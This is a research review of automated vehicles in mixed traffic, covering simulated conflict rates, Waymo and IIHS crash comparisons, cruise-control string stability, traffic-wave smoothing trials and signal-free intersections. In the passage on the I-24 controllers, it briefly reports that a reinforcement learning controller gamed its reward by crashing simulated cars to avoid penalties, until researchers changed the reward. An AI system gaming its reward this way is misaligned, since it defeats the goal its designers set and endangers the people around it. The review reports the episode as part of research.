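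In all of these studies, the researchers set human behaviour in advance, so a simulated driver behaves the same after meeting a thousand automated cars as after meeting none. Few researchers have examined how automated vehicles influence the people driving near them, according to *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues, 2025). If drivers do adapt to automated cars, the curves could change a good deal at the middle shares.

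The automated cars are idealised too, and usually perceive everything around them correctly. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real automated cars might have new kinds of crash, such as those caused by perception errors. Leaving these out makes automation look safer than it is, while leaving out drunk and distracted drivers makes it look less beneficial. Nobody knows which omission has the larger effect at a given automated share.

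Some researchers try to estimate crashes from conflicts. Oikonomou's doctoral thesis, which NRSO also describes, converts times to collision into crash risk and checks the results against observed crash patterns. This improves on a raw count of conflicts. But the available crash records come from roads where people drive almost all the vehicles, so the check provides little evidence about whether the same conversion holds at an automated share of 50%.

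### Does danger peak near a share of 50%?

Andrew Miller, who writes Changing Lanes, predicts that roads will be most dangerous when automated vehicles make up 45–55% of traffic. Below about 30%, he says, human driving habits still prevail and automated cars adapt to them. Above 60% or 70%, there are enough automated cars to coordinate with one another. In between, neither set of habits prevails, so a driver cannot tell whether the next car will stop for an obstacle that nobody else can see, keep going, or hand control back to a person who is out of practice. Miller supports the prediction with imagined scenarios and gives no crash data.

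The prediction has some mathematical support. If vehicles meet at random, mixed encounters are most common when the automated share is 50%. But if full automation is safer than human driving, any peak in total risk in the encounter model comes before the share reaches 50%.

The Munich results offer the best support for a peak near 50%. With the same threshold for all vehicles, conflicts peaked at 40%, but the difference between 40% and 60% was not statistically significant, so the true peak could well be between them. Madrid's peak at 40% also offers some support. But the Munich peak disappears with the lower threshold, and the Madrid peak might shrink too.

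The Munich breakdown also fits poorly with Miller's explanation. At an automated share of 40%, an automated car would follow another automated car in 16% of all pairs if the cars were arranged at random, but those pairs produced 26% of the conflicts. Mixed pairs would make up 48% of the total, and they produced 51% of the conflicts, close to their share. By this count, pairs of automated cars had the highest conflict rate. If confusion between people and machines were the main cause, one would expect mixed pairs to have the highest rate.

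Several studies contradict Miller's prediction. On the Granada motorway and at the Toronto junctions, conflicts or expected crashes had fallen well below their starting level when half the vehicles were automated. Near Geelong, the rate per human driver was lowest at 60% automation and then rose, in the range where Miller expects conditions to improve.

A more recent simulation study, *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (Sekar and Nezamoddini, 2025), found the fewest safety violations at middle shares of automated cars. Sekar and Nezamoddini trained a program to control the traffic lights and assign lanes at a four-way junction, and ran it 20 times at each share. Safety violations, which include short times to collision, averaged 5,540 with no automated cars, 4,817 at a share of 40%, 4,931 at 60% and 5,417 at 100%. They suggest that too much coordination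 among automated cars may cause problems at the highest shares. But the runs at 40% varied so much that the increase from 40% to 100% could be due to chance. The result also may not apply to ordinary junctions, because the controller could reserve lanes for one type of vehicle and the automated cars had perfect communication.

Miller's argument depends on hand gestures, drivers who have lost the habit of driving, and cars that return control at a bad moment. The driver models in these simulations include none of these, so the results do not refute it. The simulations do show that mixing the two kinds of vehicle does not automatically produce a peak near 50%. Whether a peak appears there depends on how the automated cars drive, and on whether one measures crash risk for the whole road or only for the people still driving.

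The prediction has not yet been tested on real roads. Even in cities where driverless taxis are common, human drivers far outnumber them. Miller also counts cars with driver assistance, so some roads may reach 50% by that measure much sooner than they would with driverless cars alone. To tell when a road reached 50%, researchers would need to know how many drivers had the assistance switched on at the time. A proper test would also need crash records from similar roads at several levels of automation.

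For now, crash records cover only traffic with a low automated share. They can show whether a driverless car among human drivers crashes more or less often than a person would in its place.

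## What do the crash records of driverless cars among human drivers show?

Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo publishes figures for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, and reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. Over that distance they had about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have had. They had about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury instead of 58, which is 95% fewer. The figures include injuries to anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

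The 1,023 is an estimate of what would have happened if people had driven the same distance. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage from the counties it serves, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the injury figure, because a federal study estimated that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. For its own cars, it uses the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison in a journal, as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), based on 56.7 million miles of driving.

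### An outside check by insurers

Waymo has an interest in the result, so it helps that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They merged duplicates and removed incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human at the wheel or were not crashes, leaving 736 crashes.

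Most of these crashes were too minor to compare with those in police records, because companies had to report even scrapes that a private driver would never mention. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side were ignored. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. Of those crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

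The 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Those 50 million miles are part of Waymo's 271 million, so the two studies' samples overlap. But the studies treat unreported crashes differently, as Waymo adds an allowance for them to the human figure while IIHS removes minor crashes from the automated one.

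Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The gap was smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix mainly because the human rate was lower, at 2.40 crashes per million miles compared with 4.63. Waymo's own rate differed less, at 1.56 in San Francisco and 1.10 in Phoenix. One reason for the difference in human rates could be that Arizona's threshold for a police-reported crash is $300 of damage, while California's is $1,000. The San Francisco human rate also includes driving in Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo drove mostly in the city itself.

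Waymo's data put the cities in a different order. Among these three cities, its reduction in injury crashes is largest in San Francisco, at 90%, because it estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the streets its cars use. Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 1.27 for the whole urban area. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only part of this fivefold difference. Much of the rest probably comes from the weight Waymo gives to dense, crash-prone districts. That adjustment is reasonable, but without it the reduction could look much smaller. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is only 47% below the IIHS figure of 1.27. Its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both comparisons, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

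### Which crashes remain

Waymo's reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes than for most other types:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
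| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All other types | about 109 | about 41 | −62% |
| Total | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |

These numbers allow a rough estimate of *m*, the risk of a mixed encounter in the encounter model, because almost every vehicle that a Waymo car meets has a human driver. Intersection, front-to-rear and side-by-side crashes total 115, or 18% of the human figure of 641. If *h*, the risk when two human drivers meet, is 1, then *m* is about 0.18 for injury crashes of these types. Because *m* is far below 1, total risk should fall from the start of the transition, at least with these cars.

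Front-to-rear crashes make up 169 of the 1,023 injury crashes expected with human drivers, or about 17%. For Waymo, the figure is 88 of 182, or about 48%. The number of front-to-rear crashes fell by almost half, but their share rose because the other types fell by 89%, from about 854 to 94. The larger share therefore does not mean that people crash into the back of driverless cars unusually often.

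The share of front-to-rear crashes also depends on which crashes are counted. In the IIHS data, it was about the same for Waymo (30%) and human drivers (31%). This may be because Waymo's table includes any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues generally did not count a crash as police-reportable if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Such complaints are common after minor rear-end crashes.

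Waymo's table combines crashes in which its car hit the vehicle ahead with those in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues separated the two for crashes between two vehicles. Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Other drivers hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human-driven cars. The second result is uncertain because there were so few crashes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so the true rate could be about the same for both.

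Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the same question across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Most of them do not publish their mileage, so Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one car in front and one behind. Without Waymo the ratio was about 14 per 100, but the sample was small enough that the true ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 45 per 100.

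Jang used a language model to classify the written descriptions of crashes, but relied on the recorded points of contact for this result. This was because companies write the descriptions themselves, and the model's classifications tended to follow their version of events. Of 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the model identified only 7.

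Applying Jang's ratio to Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes gives a rough estimate that other drivers hit a Waymo in about 78 of them and a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead in about 10. Human drivers would have had 169 such crashes over the same distance, about 85 of each kind. By this estimate, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead almost 90% less often than human drivers would, but are hit from behind only about 7% less often, a reduction that could easily be chance.

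This estimate combines data from different years and companies, and IIHS found a more favourable 40% reduction. Both calculations suggest that automation has mostly removed the rear-end crashes that the automated car could prevent by braking in time. Preventing the automated car from being hit from behind still depends on the following driver noticing that it has stopped.

### Do driverless cars cause people to hit them?

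A car that brakes for no visible reason could cause another vehicle to hit it from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's reports on 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those 48 happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where a human driver would normally have been waiting too. Another 13 happened while it was moving, 6 while it was giving way, and 4 after it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger.

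The car's behaviour may have contributed to a few of the 78. One Waymo stopped because it had detected "a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. Another braked and changed lanes when a dog ran into the road, and the driver behind hit it. In a third case, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it. The driver of a fifth tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck, though neither vehicle touched the Waymo. The pickup went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

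Understanding AI concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. A connected automated car behind a Waymo would have been alerted at once that the Waymo was stopping, so in that sense these mistakes belong to the period when automated and human-driven cars share the road. But they happened because cautiously designed cars met human drivers, not because the cars were designed on the assumption that other vehicles would be automated.

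Crash counts can't show how often abrupt braking by automated cars leads to rear-end crashes. Jang's method assumes that other drivers hit automated cars from behind about as often as one would expect from the amount of driving those cars do. If abrupt braking makes such crashes more common, the method makes automated cars look better at avoiding collisions than they are. Jang found no sign of this, because the automated cars in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. However, a car that has braked hard may still be rolling when the vehicle behind hits it, so the figures do not rule out a braking problem. A better test would compare how sharply both kinds of car slowed down in the seconds before other drivers hit them.

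### How later data changed the early picture

The rear-end pattern appears in the earliest public crash records of automated cars. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) examined 12 crashes of test cars in California and found the automated car at fault in only one. In most of the others, the other driver seemed to have expected the car to behave differently. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) extended the count to 26 crashes. Rear-end collisions made up 62%, about twice the share for ordinary cars, and usually another driver had hit a test car that was stopped or moving slowly. In the one case where a test car ran into the vehicle ahead, a person was driving the test car.

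Favarò and colleagues took the high share as a sign that the technology was preventing other kinds of crash. Waymo's later injury data support this, since those other kinds have fallen by 89%.

Their comparison of crash rates has held up less well. They calculated one crash per 42,000 miles for automated cars and one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars, which made automated cars look about twelve times as dangerous. But California required companies to report any damage at all, while the conventional figure included only crashes serious enough to appear in national statistics. The conventional rate also counted a collision between two cars as one crash while including the miles driven by both. In Waymo's national figures for 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 vehicles in crashes. When Teoh and colleagues used similar reporting thresholds and counted vehicles for both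 groups, the automated rate was about a third of the human one, though the automated cars had also had several years to improve.

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared each of 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California with five human-driven crashes at the same or similar places. The automated vehicles' crashes were less often rear-end or side-impact collisions. However, the odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles, and the odds that the vehicle was turning were about twice as high.

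Abdel-Aty and Ding describe these results as higher accident risks, but the data cover crashes and not miles driven, so they can't show that. Suppose automated cars had 80% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in daylight and 50% fewer at dusk. They would be safer at both times, but the odds that one of their crashes happened at dusk would be 2.5 times the human odds. The result may still point to a real weakness in poor light, or at least a smaller advantage.

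The result for turning also looks less worrying in newer data. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. That comparison covers one kind of turn and depends partly on how the language model classified the crashes. But Waymo's 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, where many turns take place, is consistent with Jang's finding.

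The older study's figures on rear-end crashes are close to Jang's. Abdel-Aty and Ding counted 252 cases in which a human-driven car hit a Level 4 vehicle from behind and 67 in which the Level 4 vehicle hit the other car from behind. A person was driving the Level 4 vehicle in 72% of those 67 cases. Among Level 4 vehicles that were driving themselves, about 161 were hit from behind and 19 hit another car. That is again about 12 vehicles hitting another car for every 100 that were hit, although the two studies use some of the same reports.

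### Is the average human driver the right comparison?

Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes a common objection in its title, that human drivers set too low a bar. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that a crash rate below this average does not make a car "safe", but they defend the comparison because it reflects how people actually drive. It seems the right starting point for the period when driverless cars and human drivers share the road, since a driverless car replaces some of the driving that people do now. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would show how much room for improvement remains, but their crash rate is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive.

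A study led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so modern safety equipment explains little of the gap.

Empty cars also explain part of the lower injury rate. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they studied had nobody aboard, which leaves fewer people to injure. In Jang's data, 28% of the more serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% when the car had someone in it. If all of Waymo's crashes had injured people at that higher rate, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 182, still 72% below the human figure. Waymo also points out that it had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

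Hubbard's figure of 47.9% empty miles in California means that Waymo drives about 1.9 miles for each mile with a rider, so the 82% reduction becomes about 66% when measured per mile with a rider. The lower figure would be fairer for someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own car, but not for someone choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi, which also drives empty miles.

The data are still too limited to compare death rates. At the human rate in the IIHS study, cars would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison. Crash counts also leave out failures that may not end in a collision, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking a junction during a power cut.

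### How far the results extend to higher automated shares

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that driverless cars are safer "on a limited scale". Waymo accounted for about one mile in 4,400 in the IIHS study, and at that share an automated car almost never meets another one. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between cars of Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in 2023, but such crashes are too rare to calculate a rate. If vehicles met at random, 9% of encounters would be between two automated cars when 30% of vehicles were automated, and 36% when 60% were. Pairs of automated cars had the highest rate of conflicts in the Munich simulation, but the crash records contain almost no evidence about them.

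The value of 0.18 for *m* could also change as drivers get used to automated cars, but no city yet has enough of these cars for anyone to tell whether it does.

The figures also describe the cars of just one company, Waymo, which is the only US operator whose published mileage allowed IIHS to calculate a crash rate. Tesla removes the descriptions from its crash reports, according to Understanding AI, and China releases no public crash data, although Baidu's driverless service is very large. Another manufacturer could have a much higher crash rate, and nobody outside the company would be able to calculate it.

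Waymo built its cars for the traffic they drive in now. Their record is good evidence that cars designed for mixed traffic can be much safer than human drivers when nearly everyone else on the road is human. It doesn't show whether an end-state design with a half-second gap between cars would be safe, especially since the published comparisons leave out freeways, where cars would gain the most from following so closely.

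## What fails when vehicles built to cooperate with each other meet human drivers?

Two well-studied end-state designs depend on messages between machines. In the first, cars can follow each other closely because each one broadcasts its braking by radio to the car behind. In the second, cars cross a junction without traffic lights because a computer assigns each one a time. A human-driven car neither sends nor receives these messages. A car designed for close following can leave a longer gap behind a human-driven car, which keeps it safe but removes most of the benefit until nearly every car has a radio. A junction without lights has no such fallback, so engineers have to restore the lights.

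### Cruise control with and without a radio link

Adaptive cruise control uses a radar or camera to keep a chosen time gap behind the vehicle ahead. The driver still steers and watches the road, so on its own it is Level 1 automation. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, model it with a standard equation:

acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − *d* − *T* × own speed) + *k*₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

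Here *d* is the distance the car keeps at a standstill and *T* is the time gap. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car corrects an error in its gap and a difference in speed, respectively.

The radio-linked form, called cooperative adaptive cruise control, has one more term. Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging vehicle connectivity and autonomy to stabilize flow in mixed traffic conditions*, write it as a constant, *f*, multiplied by the acceleration of the car ahead, which is received by radio. If *f* is 0.8 and the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the follower starts braking at 4 as soon as the message arrives, before its gap or speed difference has changed much.

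The extra term matters most in a long line of cars. A line is string stable if a braking disturbance shrinks as it passes back from car to car. If each car's change in speed is 0.9 times that of the car ahead, a slowdown of 10 kilometres an hour shrinks to 3.5 after ten cars. If the ratio is 1.1, the slowdown grows to 26.

Engineers calculate this ratio with a transfer function, Γ, which divides the follower's speed change by the leader's for disturbances of every frequency. For the cruise control equation above, with sensors and brakes that respond instantly,

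Γ(*z*) = (*k*₂*z* + *k*₁) ÷ (*z*² + (*k*₂ + *k*₁*T*)*z* + *k*₁)

where *z* = *iω* for a disturbance of frequency *ω*. The line is string stable if the size of Γ never exceeds 1. Working this out for every frequency gives a simple test:

*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

A longer time gap helps damp disturbances because it increases the left side. With the radio link, the right side drops from 2 to 2(1 − *f*), for *f* between 0 and 1. At *f* = 0.8, the left side only has to reach 0.4, which allows a much shorter gap. Delays in sensors, radios and brakes make the test harder to pass, with or without the radio link.

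When the car ahead has no radio, the last term disappears and the requirement returns to 2. The linked car then needs a longer gap or a stronger response to avoid passing a larger disturbance to the cars behind. Like the car with the half-second gap, it also needs more room to avoid a collision.

### Why most of the benefit comes late

A car can use the short gap only if both it and the car ahead are linked. If a fraction *p* of cars are linked and their order is random, *p*² of all cars meet this condition. If those cars keep a gap of 0.6 seconds and all others keep 1.4 seconds, the mean gap is 1.4 − 0.8*p*² seconds. The last column of the table shows how many cars a lane can then carry at 30 metres per second, if each car is 5 metres long.

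| Share of linked cars | Cars that can use the short gap | Mean time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.40 s | 2,300 |
| 20% | 4% | 1.37 s | 2,350 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.20 s | 2,630 |
| 80% | 64% | 0.89 s | 3,410 |
| 90% | 81% | 0.75 s | 3,920 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 s | 4,700 |

When half of the cars have the equipment, the mean gap has fallen by only 14%, compared with 57% at full adoption. The lane has gained about a seventh of the extra capacity that full adoption would bring. About a third of that extra capacity comes as the share of equipped cars rises from 90% to 100%.

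Linked cars could locate one another and drive in groups, or a city could reserve a lane for them. If they instead make up 50% of traffic and are mixed in randomly, a string of linked cars contains two cars on average, and the first has to keep the long gap.

These figures depend on every linked car correctly detecting whether the car ahead has a working link, and leaving a longer gap if it doesn't. If linked cars kept the 0.6-second gap even behind cars without a working link, the road would reach the higher capacity sooner, but with the risk already described for the half-second gap. Human drivers who copied the short gaps around them would run the same risk.

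### Tests of cruise control already on sale

Cars with unlinked adaptive cruise control have been on the road for years, so researchers can test how they behave in a line. Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most tests, one car followed a lead vehicle that changed speed on a schedule. The team then fitted the cruise control equation, with an added sensor delay, to each car model at its shortest and longest gap settings.

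All seven models were string unstable at both settings. With the fitted values, the left side of the simple test is between 0.3 and 0.9, well short of the 2 needed to pass, even before counting the delay. The model that the team later tested in a line scores about 0.6 at its shortest gap setting, about 0.8 seconds. It would need a gap of about 2.5 seconds to pass unless it responded more strongly to changes in speed.

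To check the result on the road, the team put seven cars of that model in a line behind a lead vehicle travelling at 50 miles an hour. When the lead vehicle slowed by 6 miles an hour, each car behind it braked harder than the one ahead, and the seventh slowed by 25 miles an hour. The slowdown grew by about 23% per car. The seventh car dropped below the minimum speed at which its cruise control worked, and control went back to the driver.

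This handover came when the car was braking hardest. A driver at the back of the line had done nothing unusual and could not have seen the small slowdown that started it. In the team's simulations, slowdowns usually grew more slowly with the longest gap setting, though two models showed almost no difference. Some simulated lines ended in collisions, but the simulations left out emergency braking, which the real cars have.

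The fault is closer to an ordinary defect and is not a weakness of an end-state design. All seven following cars had the same automation and still amplified the disturbance, so filling the road with more of them would not help. The defect shows up only when several of the cars drive together, so a manufacturer that tested one car behind one other car might never notice it.

The test also does not show that cruise control makes traffic less stable than it is now. Human drivers amplify disturbances too, and Gunter and colleagues, who did not test them for comparison, caution that the commercial systems might still do better. In later field tests, Shi and Li (2021) found that how much traffic a road can carry depends heavily on the gap setting, according to Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*.

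### One controlled car on a ring road

Another design is meant to work when almost all other drivers are human. The automated car leaves extra room and drives at a steadier speed than the car ahead. When the car ahead brakes and speeds up again, the gap shrinks and then reopens, so the drivers behind see little change in the automated car's speed.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that Stern and colleagues published in 2018. Twenty-two vehicles started evenly spaced and at the same speed on a circular track 260 metres round. Twenty-one had human drivers, who did not know the experiment's purpose and were told to drive safely and close the gap ahead. Stop-and-go waves soon appeared, although nothing blocked the track. When the researchers switched on the control in the remaining car, the waves died out, and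 fuel use and heavy braking fell.

*Increasing Traffic Throughput by Controlling Autonomous Vehicles at Low Penetration Rates* (Keane and Gao, 2019) reports that traffic flow rose 14%, from 1,827 to 2,085 vehicles an hour, with one autonomous car in 22. At that share, about 4.5%, only about one car in 480 could use the short gap between linked cars.

Keane and Gao simulated a similar ring and looked for the best settings for the controlled car. Without control, traffic averaged 11.38 metres per second, although the road would have allowed 15. With its default settings, the controller from the track experiment raised the average to 14.06, but it opened gaps too small to absorb the waves quickly. The best settings raised the average to 14.52, 28% above the uncontrolled speed. An equation designed to imitate human drivers reached 14.47 once Keane and Gao had tuned it for the task. In this case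 at least, tuning the car for the traffic behind it mattered more than the choice of equation.

It is easier for a car to damp traffic waves on a single-lane ring than on a motorway. On the ring, the same wave reaches the car repeatedly, so the car has many chances to damp it, and no other driver can move into the gap the car leaves. On a motorway, a wave passes the car only once, and other drivers can cut in.

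### The Interstate 24 test

In November 2022, a group of four US universities tested the idea by driving 100 specially equipped cars for five days on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The road carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The researchers expected the controlled cars to make up 1–3% of traffic, or one for roughly every 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles.

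*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes the two layers of the control system. A central computer combined live traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Software in the car then adjusted its speed, in most cases through the factory-installed cruise control. The cars did not exchange data directly with each other. The drivers around them needed no equipment and did not have to know about the test.

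*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes training one of the controllers by trial and error in simulation. The team first rewarded the controller for saving its own car's fuel. The controller learned to crash simulated cars to avoid penalties, and a later version that did save its own fuel did not improve traffic as a whole. When the team changed the reward to include the fuel used by the 24 human-driven cars behind, the simulated crashes stopped and the whole group's fuel economy rose by 20%.

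The version that went on the road could only change the cruise control's speed and choose among gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. It had less control over the car than earlier versions, but it kept the manufacturer's safety functions and worked on nearly 100 vehicles. In a simulation using real traffic data, with 4% of cars controlled, it improved fuel economy by 9.1%.

Hayat and colleagues tested a single car with a different controller on the road. The car, a Toyota RAV4, drove in one of four lanes during the morning rush hour while 276 roadside cameras recorded the traffic around it. As it passed through one stop-and-go wave, the variance of speed was 19.6 among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, which is 52% lower. In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued through the whole stretch.

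The effect faded with distance. Compared with the same cars ahead, the variance was 52% lower when the team counted cars up to 600 metres behind, only 22% lower up to 1,000 metres, and 5% higher up to 1,400 metres. If cars in dense traffic are about 25 metres apart from front to front, 600 metres holds about 24 of them, so one controlled car in every 24, or roughly 4%, might keep a whole lane steady. At 1%, controlled cars in the same lane would be 2.5 kilometres apart on average, and most drivers would be too far behind one to benefit.

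This result comes from one car and one wave, and the wave might have weakened a little anyway. The controller switched off after a close cut-in or very hard braking by the car ahead. In slow traffic, the driver then had to follow its commands by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat watched the screen. The radar also stopped detecting the car ahead several times. The researchers measured speeds, not crashes, so any safety benefit is inferred from the reasonable assumption that less stopping and starting means fewer rear-end collisions.

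Human drivers limit how far an automated car can steady traffic. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Wu calculated that controlled cars could remove traffic waves if they were evenly spaced and made up 6% of traffic. Wu assumed that all drivers were identical and reacted without delay. When Li and colleagues added delays and differences between drivers, one automated car could steady fewer human-driven cars behind it. Their own controller depends on a different end-state assumption, that every car in the group, including the human-driven ones, sends data by radio.

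Researchers are still estimating how much a wider rollout could reduce emissions. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses more than 500,000 vehicle paths recorded by cameras on the same motorway.

### Crossings without traffic lights

In 2004, Dresner and Stone proposed replacing traffic lights with reservations. *On the Traffic Impacts of Optimally Controlled Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes their first version, which controlled an intersection of two one-way roads where all vehicles travelled at similar speeds.

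As a car approaches the junction, it sends the junction's computer its expected arrival time, speed, size and route. The computer divides the crossing into small squares and works out which ones the car would cover at each moment. If no other car has reserved those squares for those moments, the computer confirms the reservation, and the car must arrive on time and keep to its route. Otherwise, the computer rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends a new one. When traffic is light, most cars cross without stopping, and two cars on crossing routes may pass through the same spot within a second or so of each other.

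One human driver is enough to break this arrangement, because the driver has no way to request a reservation or tell the computer whether the car will turn. Even if a screen displayed an arrival time, few people could meet it closely enough. At 15 metres per second, a driver who is one second late is 15 metres, or about three car lengths, behind the scheduled position. The computer would have to keep the driver's possible routes clear for several seconds, and every car with a reservation across them would have to wait.

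Dresner and Stone later added traffic lights for human drivers. They cross on green as usual, and the computer treats the routes from a green lane as occupied. Automated cars can still cross from a red lane if they can reserve squares that nobody else needs. When there are few human drivers, the lights can stay red in most lanes most of the time, which leaves more room for reservations.

People wait longer as a result. Suppose four lanes lead into a junction and each gets 10 seconds of green in turn. A driver who arrives at a random moment, with no queue, waits about 11 seconds on average. If 12 lanes take 10-second turns, the average wait rises to about 50 seconds. Engineers can give several lanes green at once, as ordinary lights do, but that leaves less of the junction free for automated cars.

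Automated cars lose time too, because they can get stuck behind human drivers. A car with a confirmed reservation cannot use it if a human driver ahead is waiting at a red light. If three cars are ahead in the lane, the chance that all of them are automated is 12.5% when half of all cars are automated, and 73% when 90% are. As with short gaps, most of the benefit comes near the end of the transition.

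*Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Hsieh and Kumar, 2018) reviews several other attempts to let human drivers use such junctions. One reserves an exclusive time for each human driver who arrives, which requires special lights and changes to the lanes. Another processes a request on the driver's behalf, but an automated car waiting in front can block a driver who has a green light. A third lets the junction's computer override the driver's controls when a crash is likely. This would work only in cars that accept such commands, and most human-driven cars do not.

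### Proofs of safety for any mix

In *Towards Provably Safe Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-driven and Automated Vehicles*, Liu, Ma and Kumar (2018) prove that if everyone follows certain rules, cars will not collide, whatever the mix of human-driven and automated vehicles on the road. A proof can cover every situation its assumptions allow, while simulations only test the situations that researchers think to include.

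The main rule for automated cars depends on who is behind them. They can brake harder than human drivers, but using that ability might cause the person behind to hit them. An automated car followed by a human must therefore leave enough room to stop with only the braking a human driver could manage, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as a machine can. At equal speeds *v*, leaving out a fixed minimum distance and small terms for how often the computer updates, the required gap is

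*v*² ÷ (2 × human braking) − *v*² ÷ (2 × automated braking)

The Madrid simulation uses approximate braking values of 5 metres per second squared for human drivers and 9 for automated cars. At 30 metres per second, a human driver therefore needs about 90 metres to stop and an automated car about 50, so a human following an automated car must leave a gap of 40 metres, or about 1.3 seconds. If the car behind is also automated, the two stopping distances cancel, which leaves little more than the fixed minimum gap. A group of linked cars driving close together must also keep to the gentler limit when a human driver is behind it, so none of its members may brake harder than that driver could.

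The rules for human drivers are simpler than those for automated cars, but real drivers may not follow them. Human drivers must keep a minimum distance, and the formula for it has no separate term for reaction time. At equal speeds, it requires little more than the fixed minimum, but a driver who takes a second to react at 30 metres per second needs about 30 metres more. On roads with several lanes, automated cars use a driver's turn signal to detect a planned lane change, and treat the change as already under way. They get no such signal from a driver who changes lanes without indicating.

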